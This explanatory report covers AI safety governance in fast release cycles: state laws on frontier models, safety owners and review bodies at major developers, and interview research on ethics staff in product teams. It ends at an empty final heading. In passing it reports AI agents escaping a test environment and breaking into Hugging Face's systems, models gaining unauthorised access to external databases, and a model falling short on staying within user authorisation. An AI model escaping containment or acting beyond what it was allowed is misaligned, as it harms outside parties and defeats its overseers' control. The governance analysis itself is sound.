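# Safety roles, pre-release review and mandatory incident reporting in fast AI release cycles

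## How AI models are released and where safety duties attach

An AI model is a large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer uses to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer or working code. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, build the most capable models, which lawmakers call frontier models. These companies release new models and revise existing ones throughout the year.

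California enacted the first American state law on the safety of such models, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in September 2025. New York followed with the RAISE Act and Illinois with SB 315. The European Union's AI Act is older and broader in scope. Broadly, these laws require developers to publish how they manage severe risks, document their models and report certain incidents to the authorities. Developers' own policies also name people responsible for safety and require checks before a release. Developers have to do all of this within a production process that runs on a timescale of weeks.

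### The basic terms

A safety owner is a named person or body answerable for the safety of a model or product, whether or not they can stop its release. For example, the duty manager of a swimming pool is answerable for the swimmers' safety even if they need head office's approval to close the pool.

Pre-release review means the checks and the approval decision that a model or update must pass before release, much as a new restaurant must pass an inspection before it opens. Checks alone do not count as review if the model can be released regardless of the results.

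An incident is an event in which a model, or the way people run it, causes harm or defeats a safeguard. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have caused an incident but did not.

The reporting threshold is the test for whether a company must report an event. Some traffic rules, for example, require drivers to report a crash to the police only if someone is hurt or the damage exceeds a set amount. The reporting deadline is the time allowed for the report, counted from a stated starting event. If a travel insurer allows 30 days from the discovery of a theft, a traveller who notices the loss a week late still has the full 30 days. If the period started at the theft itself, the traveller would have only 23 days left.

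### One release cycle

The cycle starts with pretraining. The developer runs a huge collection of text and other data through the model and repeatedly adjusts its weights to make it better at predicting what comes next. This takes weeks or months on thousands of chips. The resulting model has absorbed a lot of knowledge but follows instructions poorly.

Legal duties can attach as early as the first day of a training run. New York and Illinois repeat most of the wording of California's SB 53, so its text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), shows where duties attach in all three states. SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). That total includes computing the developer intends to use, so the law can cover a company before it reaches the threshold.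 A large developer must also describe how it protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering.

In post-training, which comes next, staff train the model on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to favour whatever scored well. Many of these tasks now give the model tools such as a web browser or a command line, so it takes actions on computers while still in training. California adds the computing used at this stage to the original total. A developer that used 8 × 10^25 operations on pretraining and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning would total 1.1 × 10^26 and be covered, though neither step alone would have crossed the threshold.

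During training, the developer saves intermediate versions, called checkpoints, and may branch several candidates from one of them. A test result describes the checkpoint that reviewers tested, and a few more days of training can change the behaviour they measured. Deciding which results still hold for the released version is one of a safety owner's less visible jobs.

Evaluation overlaps with all this. Testers measure what the model can do (such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping with work on a pathogen), how it behaves when acting on its own, and how well its safeguards resist attempts to break them. A pre-release review fits naturally here. The safety owner compares the results with the limits in the company's safety framework, its published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a limit is reached. Giving the model to testers outside the company, as sometimes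 happens, does not count as deployment under SB 53 if the primary purpose is development or evaluation, so it does not trigger a duty to publish.

Companies often start using a model internally well before the public hears of it. Employees use it to write code, run experiments or help build its successor, sometimes with wide access to company systems. Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must cover how the company reviews its risk assessments when it decides to use a model "extensively internally", a phrase the statute does not define. The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets.

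The staged rollout comes next. A small group of customers gets the model first, and the developer widens access if monitoring shows no problem. AGORA's copy of the law defines deploying a frontier model as letting an outside party use, change or copy it, or build it into other programs. Giving the first paying customer access therefore counts as deployment, and the developer must publish its transparency report by then rather than at the general launch. A company that calls its first customers evaluators could argue for waiting, but the strength of that argument would depend on what the customers were mainly doing with the model.

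The transparency report must appear before or at the same time as the release. It includes the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card, the document that developers already publish with a new model, can include all of this information. The law imposes no waiting period, and no state official has to approve the model before release.

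A model keeps changing after public release. The developer may retrain it slightly, rewrite the standing instructions that precede every conversation, adjust a filter, or connect a new tool. Many of these updates don't change the model's name. Even without an update, one name can cover several versions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, keeps a table of released models with separate columns for the model and its version. The table lists Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 19, 2026) under the version "gemini-3.5-flash_high".

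A new transparency report is required only for a "substantially modified" version of a model. A large developer's own framework must explain how the company decides whether a modification is substantial, so the developer determines which modifications require a new report. Incident reporting duties apply throughout the release cycle, whether or not a modification is substantial, and California's prescribed form includes a field for whether the incident was associated with internal use.

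### Which developers the laws cover

The three state laws use the same two tests. A company is a frontier developer if its computing exceeds 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Every frontier developer must provide the basic transparency report and incident reports, and large ones must also provide a safety framework, risk summaries and reports on internal use.

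| Law | Developers covered | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same two tests | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market, with more duties for models posing "systemic risk" | August 2, 2025 for new general-purpose models |

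Of the three laws, California's has been in effect the longest. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill New York's legislature first passed was not specific enough for large-scale models, and that the amendments she later signed brought it into line with California's law. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, exempts accredited colleges in the state for their academic research.

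The Illinois Senate passed SB 315 on May 21, 2026, and the House passed it on May 27 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The governor signed it (CBS News, *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*). The requirements for state disclosure statements and whistleblower protection start in 2027, and those for frameworks and audits start in 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives no later date for incident reports, so that duty also begins in 2027. Auditors will have to assess, among other controls, whether the company has designated and empowered senior people to carry out the law's requirements, which comes close to a legal test for a safety owner.

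Smaller frontier developers must report incidents, but New York's and Illinois's fines for failing to report (up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones) apply only to large developers. A company below the computing threshold has no duties under these laws, however capable its model is. California's legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions.

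The EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Its law applies to any company that places a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Separate duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to screen applicants, take effect later.

No federal statute overrides the state laws, but Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a year of attempts to do so by executive action. The main House bill, the FRONTIER Act, uses the same 10^26 threshold. As introduced in July 2026, it would have barred states from placing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, co-sponsor Lori Trahan proposed preserving stronger state laws, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for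 One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the full text of that version has not appeared. For now, the three states set what Davis Wright Tremaine calls a de facto national standard, because frontier developers sell their models nationwide.

### The pace, and the problem it creates

Epoch AI combines many test results into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place on it for about a year. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024 and that the lead then changed hands 17 times up to June 2026. The median stay at the top in that period was about seven weeks, and the longest, by OpenAI's o1, was just over three months.

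These figures measure how often the lead changes hands among companies, so one developer may go longer than seven weeks between its leading models. The count also leaves out releases that failed to take first place, smaller models and unnamed updates. It is still a fair measure of how long an advantage lasts. The legal schedule looks slow by comparison. A large developer in California must review its framework at least once a year, and at the recent rate the lead would change hands about seven times in that period.

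Holding a finished model for four more weeks of testing could let a competitor move ahead, since four weeks is over half of the median stay at the top. If every company waited four weeks, none would lose its place, but the state laws set no minimum review period, so a careful company cannot count on the others to wait. Developers of closed models also face pressure from open-weight models, which anyone can download. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. It is less clear how much money a few weeks of delay costs, because first place on an index is not the same as revenue, and customers have reasons to prefer a model that works reliably.

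There are also too many updates to give each one the same review. If a full review takes two weeks, one team can finish six in a quarter. A company that changes its models more often than that needs several teams, or has to give some updates a full review and others a quick check. It has to choose which updates get a full review before that review can show which are dangerous. A change to a few lines of standing instructions may look trivial but alter how a model behaves for every user, while a large retraining may turn out harmless.

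The hardest part of deciding where safety duties attach may be timing. Pre-release review takes place before a model leaves the company, which made sense when a model could do little harm before then. But a model that uses tools during training or testing can reach outside systems if its isolation fails, before anyone has a release to decide on. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, notes that in the year after SB 53 passed, models exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to external databases. It predicts that such incidents will become more frequent and more consequential as capabilities improve. When an incident happens during training, the useful decision is whether to stop the run, and a safety owner whose authority begins at the release meeting would be too late to make it.

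## Who is responsible for safety inside AI developers

Large AI developers all employ people to work on safety but give them very different powers. Anthropic relies on one officer. OpenAI has an advisory committee with a board committee above it, Google DeepMind uses councils of senior staff, and Microsoft has a central office that works through representatives in its product teams. Job titles reveal little about these powers, so it is more useful to ask who appoints the people responsible for safety, what information they see, whether they can halt a risky training run or release, and who can overrule them.

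A weakness in one part of a safety role can make the other parts ineffective. For example, an officer who can veto a launch but sees only a summary of the tests may never learn of a problem that would justify a veto.

### Anthropic's single officer

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, makes a staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for implementing it. The officer approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts, oversees whether the work has enough resources, and decides what the policy means where its wording is unclear. Because the officer approves development as well as deployment, they can act, at least on paper, well before a release meeting.

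The officer and the chief executive make the biggest decisions together. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its released models and on any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. Company experts draft the report, and colleagues check it for weaknesses. The chief executive and the officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or deploy next.

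On a natural reading of the policy, the chief executive and the officer must both approve a launch, so the officer has something close to a veto. But the policy's governance rules include no procedure for resolving a disagreement, such as when the chief executive wants to launch on Tuesday and the officer wants two more weeks of testing. They also leave open who appoints the officer and what would protect an officer who refused to approve a launch. If the chief executive can replace the officer, the veto works only if the officer is willing to risk losing the job.

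Other people can check the officer's work. Anthropic gives the unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees, any of whom might notice an approval that the evidence did not support. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and they can report to someone other than the officer. A complaint about the officer goes to at least one board member.

The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust usually hear of a Risk Report after the chief executive and the officer have approved it. The Trust is a body of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors. The board and the Trust must also give their approval when the case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the danger that Anthropic's models add to what competitors' models already pose. For example, if a rival already sells a model that can help amateurs make a dangerous pathogen,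 Anthropic might argue that releasing a similar one would change little. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes this approval as an additional commitment for special cases. The extra approval is sensible because a company that fears falling behind has the most reason to find such an argument convincing.

Risk Reports are infrequent compared with model releases. First place among AI models changes about every seven weeks, so the lead could change two to four times between reports. Anthropic also promises a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. For ordinary releases between reports, much depends on the officer.

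### OpenAI's advisory committee

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group does the equivalent work. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints its members for one-year terms. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, staff send the group a report on what a new model can do and, if the model has dangerous capabilities, another on its safeguards. The group judges whether the model has crossed a risk threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. It can ask for more tests or seek an outside expert's opinion.

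The group then makes a recommendation, and leadership decides. Leadership can accept the remaining risk and release the model against the group's advice, or decide without the group taking part. Under the framework, the group cannot "filibuster", meaning block a decision by failing to reach one.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, recommends in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that OpenAI end this arrangement by removing leadership's ability to override the group. The appointment process is a strong argument for this change, because a member who needs the chief executive's approval to serve another year has a reason to avoid unwelcome recommendations, and the chief executive can ignore them anyway.

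The present rule also has some merit. Someone has to weigh the benefits of a release against its risks, and a committee that would be blamed for harm but not for delay might refuse any release it had doubts about. Leadership may also need to act within hours when a danger appears, before a committee can meet. A company could address both concerns by letting leadership restrict or withdraw a model immediately but requiring the agreement of the group or the board to release one.

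The group reviews every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and significant changes in how customers can use an existing one. An incremental update needs its review only if the model's capabilities have risen unexpectedly, so someone outside the group has to notice the rise first.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a legal compliance document published in May 2026, makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with California's SB 53 and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for complying with the European rules, so a regulator knows which company to pursue. For the person who makes the final decision, it refers readers to the Preparedness Framework, which points to the chief executive.

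The division between the two documents may matter in court. California can penalise a large developer that breaks the framework it published under SB 53. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, argues that the compliance document is a weaker version of the company's own framework. It complains, among other things, that the document leaves out the advisory group's responsibility for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. The document does mention the group's recommendations, and a regulator could argue that its reference to the older framework incorporates the rest. Until someone tests that argument, OpenAI may be able to drop part of the group's role without breaking the law.

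In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework after concluding that its Astra model might have reached the critical threshold for cyber capability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

### A board committee with power to halt

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the strongest formal power over safety at the company. In 2024, OpenAI made it an independent board committee with authority to delay a release until its concerns were addressed. Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

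OpenAI restructured in October 2025, leaving a non-profit foundation in control of a for-profit company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained conditions in return for not objecting. Fortune (2025) describes the central condition as a promise that safety and security decisions come before financial considerations. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI's safety committee stays with the non-profit and can require safety measures, including halting a release, even when the company's risk thresholds would allow the release.

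This last power is unusual because it would let the committee hold back a model that had passed every test in the framework, for instance if its members thought the tests were poor.

The committee has used its authority. Kolter testified in 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive Sam Altman, that the committee had twice formally asked for a delay. According to Not For Private Gain's account of the testimony, the committee's requests for more information delayed models on other occasions, and Kolter reported no resistance from the company. He was describing his own committee, and outsiders don't know which models it delayed or for how long. Even so, few safety bodies at AI companies have a public record of stopping anything.

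It is harder to judge whether the committee is independent enough. Its chair can't sit on the for-profit company's board, but he may attend that board's meetings and receives the information its directors get. Most of his fellow directors at the foundation sit on both boards. The *OpenAI Report Card*, written by critics of the company, counts two of the foundation's 11 directors who don't, Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whom the foundation appointed in September 2026. The Delaware conditions require the for-profit's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when they deal with safety and security, but directors who follow that rule may still find it hard to ignore the cost of a delay.

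The members also serve part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to support their oversight. If each of four members gave two days a month, the committee would have about 13 working days between one change of industry leader and the next. By contrast, Kolter testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, as Lopatto and Field reported. The committee can't repeat these employees' tests, so it has to rely on what they and the company's executives choose to bring to it.

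In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI promised to present its completed review of the incident to the board committee and the advisory group. It isn't publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier containment failures. If nobody had, the committee wouldn't have known to use its power to halt a release when that might have helped.

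### Councils, central offices and risk owners

Google DeepMind gives safety work to councils of its own senior staff. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google prepares a response plan when a model reaches a warning threshold, and bodies such as the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council review and approve it. Shane Legg, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist for artificial general intelligence, has led the AGI Safety Council. People of that rank understand the technology and can get other executives to respond, but they have also spent years building the models they are judging.

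Microsoft divides responsibility between a central office and representatives in its product teams. The Office of Responsible AI writes rules for the whole company and reviews sensitive uses, such as systems that could injure someone or affect their access to a job. The representatives help colleagues apply the rules and refer difficult cases to the office. They may learn of a risky feature months before a central reviewer would, but they often work for the manager who has to ship it.

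xAI, in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, set out a plan to appoint a "risk owner" for each major area, such as weapons of mass destruction or loss of control. A clear owner stops each team from assuming that another has the problem in hand. The title alone doesn't give its holder any power over a release.

| Safety owner | Who appoints them | What they see | Can they stop a release? | Who can overrule them |
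|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Officer (Anthropic) | Not stated in the policy's governance rules | Risk assessments, staff criticism and reports of breaches | Yes, by withholding approval | No stated way to settle a disagreement with the chief executive |
| Safety Advisory Group (OpenAI) | The chief executive or a designate | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | No, it recommends | The chief executive or a designate |
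| Safety and Security Committee (OpenAI) | The foundation's board, from its own members | Company briefings; its chair also receives what the for-profit's directors get | Yes, even if the model is within the thresholds | No one in the for-profit company |
| Safety councils (Google DeepMind) | Company management | Response plans for models that reach a warning threshold | They can refuse to approve the plan | Google's top executives |
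| Office of Responsible AI (Microsoft) | Company management | Sensitive uses that product teams refer to it | It can set conditions on the uses it reviews | Microsoft's top executives |

### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

Even when a committee has the power to approve releases, a release may go ahead without its approval. Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to approve releases of OpenAI's most capable models, which Microsoft was building into its own products. According to former OpenAI employees, Microsoft tested a version of the still unreleased GPT-4 with Bing users in India in late 2022, before the board had approved it.

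Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, raised the case when she testified in Musk's lawsuit. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports her view that the model itself did not present a huge risk. She objected to the precedent, because the company would need processes that people reliably followed once its models became more powerful. Her testimony calls for caution because Musk's lawyers had called her as a witness, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra, and Musk had an interest in making OpenAI look careless. But she did not exaggerate the danger, and under questioning from OpenAI's lawyers she accepted that, in her "speculative opinion", its approach to safety was better than that of Musk's own company, xAI.

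The test seems to have caused little harm, but it exposed a weakness in the process. The board was supposed to approve releases, but Microsoft had the model and ran the search engine. Nothing technical prevented an engineer from switching on the test without the board's permission. Banks handle this problem by requiring two people to enter their codes before a large payment can leave. An AI developer could similarly set its deployment system to block outside users' access to a new model until the safety owner has signed the release electronically.

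OpenAI's representatives on a joint board would also find it difficult to object to something Microsoft had done, because they would be challenging their company's largest investor and main supplier of computing. OpenAI's own directors could have raised the matter at a higher level, but only if they knew about it. Courthouse News reported that former OpenAI directors testified at the same trial about concerns they had raised over the company's safety processes.

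### Three lines of defence

Banks, insurers and other regulated businesses divide this work using an established model called the three lines of defence. The team that creates a risk is responsible for managing it. Specialists outside that team set limits and challenge its decisions. Internal auditors, who report to the board instead of to management, check that the first two lines are working. In a bank, the lending department is responsible for its bad loans, a risk department can object to how much it lends, and an auditor checks whether anyone acts on the objections.

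In *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023), AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett applied the three lines of defense model to AI companies. Research and product teams would be responsible for the risks of the AI models they build. Specialists in risk, safety and related fields would support and challenge those teams, and an internal audit team would report to the board. Schuett suggests that this structure could expose risks that nobody is covering, make risk management more effective, and help the board oversee management.

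An AI agent in training can pose a risk that no team considers its own. The product team may think the agent is not yet a product, while the security team is watching for outside intruders and the safety team is preparing for the release review. If the agent then escapes its training environment and attacks another company, each team can honestly say that somebody else was responsible. Naming an owner for every training run would make someone responsible for such risks before the release decision.

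In a separate paper, *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*, Schuett argues that internal audit can show directors whether the company's safety practices work and give employees somewhere to take a concern. He also warns that it slows work down, that management can capture it, and that it depends on auditors skilled enough to recognise a bad practice. This last problem is serious in AI because an auditor can easily confirm that a test took place, but judging whether it would have detected a dangerous model takes much the same expertise as designing the test.

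Anthropic's officer only partly fits this model. The same person helps decide what the company may deploy, oversees compliance with the policy and receives complaints about breaches of it. Combining these jobs speeds up decisions and makes it clear whom to ask. But the officer sometimes has to judge the results of their own approvals, which is why the separate route for complaints matters.

Anthropic hires an outside firm about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The policy excludes the outcomes of decisions from this review, so the firm could confirm that the officer signed every approval on time without judging whether any of them was wise.

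### How the EU Code divides responsibility

The European Union has turned a similar division into detailed guidance. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, offers developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Meta declined to sign it. The code's Safety and Security chapter asks developers to divide responsibility for systemic risk, the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models, into four parts.

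| Responsibility | What it involves | Who should normally hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee or another suitable independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run the work that creates them, such as research or product development |
| Support and monitoring | Helping with risk management and checking it | An executive who does not run that work, such as a chief risk officer |
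| Assurance | Giving the board or another independent body evidence that the processes are adequate | An internal audit head or similar, with outside auditors where appropriate |

A developer that follows this allocation can presume that it has met this part of the code. It can also choose a different allocation that suits its structure, and smaller companies have simpler options. Under the code, companies should also give the people with these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. A part-time committee with no staff would struggle to do its job, however clear its legal powers were.

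The code's most demanding rule is that the executive who monitors risk must not also run research or product development. OpenAI's recent reorganisation raises the question of whether it keeps these roles separate. According to *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, the company's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left in July 2026, and OpenAI placed the safety department under Mia Glaese, its Vice President of Research and Safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that the reorganisation would give safety engineers a say much earlier in model development, product design and launch decisions.

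Chen has a point, because safety engineers can change a design if they join a project at the start but can usually only object to it if they join at the end. However, if the same executive is responsible for both research progress and safety, a conflict between the two may be settled before anyone outside the department hears about it. The job title alone doesn't show that OpenAI is breaching the code, since the company still has a separate head of preparedness and a chief compliance officer, either of whom might do the monitoring. For European purposes, its compliance document describes the role of OpenAI Ireland Limited's board only as oversight, so it is uncertain whether directors in Dublin could delay a training run in California.

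### Outside checks added in 2026

Everyone described so far works for the developer or sits on one of its boards. After the summer's incidents, companies and governments proposed several outside checks.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed three steps to slow AI development and allow more time to manage its risks. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) lists Altman and Musk among the executives who backed him. One step was to have third-party evaluators work inside a company with continuing access to its models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

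An evaluator embedded in an AI company could see a model during training and internal deployment, before outside testers receive the finished version. But evaluators may hesitate to publish something damaging if the company chooses them, pays them and can end the arrangement. Unless they have the right to stop a release, their influence depends on whom they can tell, so being able to report directly to the board or a regulator would matter more than working inside the company.

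Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers of its Risk Reports offer a fuller model. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve their selection. They may publish anything that isn't confidential, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct. But Anthropic has to use outside reviewers only in limited cases, such as when a report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits important information.

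The timetable is another weakness. Reviewers receive the report up to a week after the board does, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. By the time they comment, the chief executive and the officer have already approved the report, and more than five weeks may have passed since the board received it. Anthropic intends to work towards finishing the outside review before the board considers a report, which would give reviewers a better chance of changing a decision.

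On September 29, 2026, Donald Trump announced a voluntary accord in which leading technology companies agreed to police themselves, according to the Associated Press. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI committed to internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor. OpenAI already had such a committee, so the auditor was the more significant addition there. The audit's value will depend on who chooses the auditor, what standard the auditor applies and who reads the result. The accord is not legally enforceable, so a company can ignore a critical audit without breaking the law.

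From 2028, Illinois will require audits that check whether senior people are both designated and empowered. This could be awkward for OpenAI, which could easily show that it has designated a Safety Advisory Group but would find it harder to show that the group has power while the chief executive can decide without it. OpenAI might do better to rely on its board committee. A good auditor would also ask for examples of a safety owner saying no and check what happened next.

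All of these schemes need qualified people who don't depend on the companies they assess. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California must strengthen its network of evaluators and assessors. The contributors to their report show how small the field is. Since working on it, one has moved to Anthropic, another to OpenAI and a third to the California office that receives incident reports. Such moves spread expertise but leave fewer experienced people with no ties to a developer or a regulator.

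OpenAI has since described changes to its internal process. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment, and another before public release. This goes some way towards giving safety staff authority before the release meeting. OpenAI had already held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, explained in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) that the model had fallen short on staying within what users had authorised.

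The November post is less definite about who makes these decisions. The company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee. This wording could allow the people running a project to move a model to its next stage without review by either body. OpenAI could clarify this by specifying which decisions must go to the group and which need the committee's consent.

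## What happens to safety staff in product teams

Officers and committees make the biggest safety decisions at AI companies, but much of the daily work falls to researchers, engineers and programme managers who deal directly with product teams. They test features and push for changes before launch. Academic researchers have interviewed these employees since at least 2019 and found that many are responsible for preventing harm but can't require anyone to act on their advice.

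*Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) calls such people "ethics owners". In Silicon Valley, "owning" a project means overseeing it across the company, usually without bearing sole responsibility. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) examines which company structures help or hinder this work. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) studies how far companies put their published principles into practice.

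| Study | Interviews | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Metcalf and colleagues | 17 people at companies with over 1,000 employees and large offices in California | Fieldwork, including meetings of ethics owners |
| Rakova and colleagues | 26 people in 19 organisations, 21 of them based in the US | A workshop with 13 small groups |
| Ali and colleagues | 25 people, four of whom worked in machine learning without a focus on ethics | About 40 hours at talks, conferences and online events |

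These are small samples of people who agreed to talk. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements. Unhappy employees may have been more willing to take part, but the agreements may also have kept some of the unhappiest from speaking.

Most participants worked on problems such as biased or intrusive products, not on models that could help someone build a weapon. But like safety staff at a frontier developer, they had to ask colleagues with a deadline to do extra work.

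### Why product teams can ignore good advice

One ethics owner told Metcalf and colleagues that technology companies reward employees for launching products, raising revenue and keeping users engaged. A manager who delays a launch to investigate a possible harm must explain the missed deadline at the annual review. If the delay prevents the harm, the manager has no visible result to report. When ethics owners met, they nearly always discussed how to include some measure of ethics in those reviews.

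Such a measure is hard to design. An intern whom Ali and colleagues call James worked at a company that depended on user engagement. His team had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving a product alone than by making it slower to use. He never saw evidence that strong during his internship. The company launched products by default, so whoever had a concern had to prove it.

Engineers sometimes asked for a target instead. When one participant recommended software for measuring fairness, engineers wanted to know whether they needed to score 80% or 85%, and he often had no clear answer. Frontier developers have partly solved this problem by setting limits in their safety frameworks before they test a model, but a framework doesn't help much with a danger its authors didn't foresee.

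Most product teams were friendly, but the ethics workers had little formal authority, so they relied on persuasion. They found out who had influence in a team and made sure that person came to the meeting. One participant, Kate, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered to help teams make a better product.

This approach works well when the safer product is also the better one. It is less useful when the right answer is to delay or drop the product. Persuasion also produced uneven results, because ethics workers spent more time with teams that welcomed them and sometimes gave up on those that didn't, so the teams that most needed checking could get the least.

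The resistance has continued. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), researchers joined a technology organisation to improve its templates, checklists and audits for responsible AI (RAI), the industry's name for work on fairness, safety and similar concerns. They found that getting project teams to engage with these tools at all was the more pressing problem. They shadowed meetings and held five formal interviews at this one organisation, so other companies may differ.

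Late consultation made the work harder. Product teams often consulted ethics staff after training a model but before deploying it, according to Ali and colleagues. By then, fixing a problem in the training data may require weeks of retraining, so a team close to launch will prefer to add a filter or a warning. Participants had better experiences when they joined at the design stage, because they could change the product's direction before anyone had built much.

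*Making the Right Thing* (2025) gives some support for starting early. Practitioners in the study assessed several ideas for AI products together and rejected some mainly on ethical grounds. Dropping an idea is much easier than dropping a finished product that a sales team has promised to customers.

Reorganisations undid some of the ethics workers' progress. James had three managers in three months and couldn't find out what earlier teams had tried, which made it harder to avoid repeating their projects. Software companies reorganise often to move people quickly to new priorities. Someone who depends on personal relationships to get anything done may have to start again after each change.

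### Responsibility without authority

Of the 26 people Rakova and colleagues interviewed, 14 worked on responsible AI alone and 11 did it as volunteers, outside their official jobs. One described colleagues asking "Whose job is this?" when a new concern came up. Several organisations created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models that were being prepared for deployment.

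The volunteers did valuable work, sometimes at risk to their careers, but a company can't count on someone volunteering before every release. Several participants thought that colleagues had listened to them only because they were senior, so a junior tester with the same evidence might have had less success.

Dave, a participant in Ali and colleagues' study, left a company where he had started the work on AI ethics. He expected that he would find a serious problem shortly before or after a launch and have to act as a whistleblower, with no protection. He felt that people in his position often weren't senior enough to tell a team to cancel a launch.

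Several groups at Rakova and colleagues' workshop proposed a veto as the remedy. They wanted individual employees, oversight committees and board members to be able to stop work on an AI system without anyone being able to overrule them. This could let one mistaken person end a useful project. Letting them pause work until a senior body had heard the objection would be less risky. The groups were discussing an imaginary company, so the exercise can't show how either version would work in practice.

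Metcalf and colleagues warn that new procedures can also create false confidence. They draw on the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster and found that NASA's engineers and managers had followed their risk procedures responsibly, yet gradually came to accept repeated signs of danger as normal. An AI company could make the same mistake if its staff approved one slightly worrying test result after another because earlier releases had caused no trouble.

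### Newer evidence

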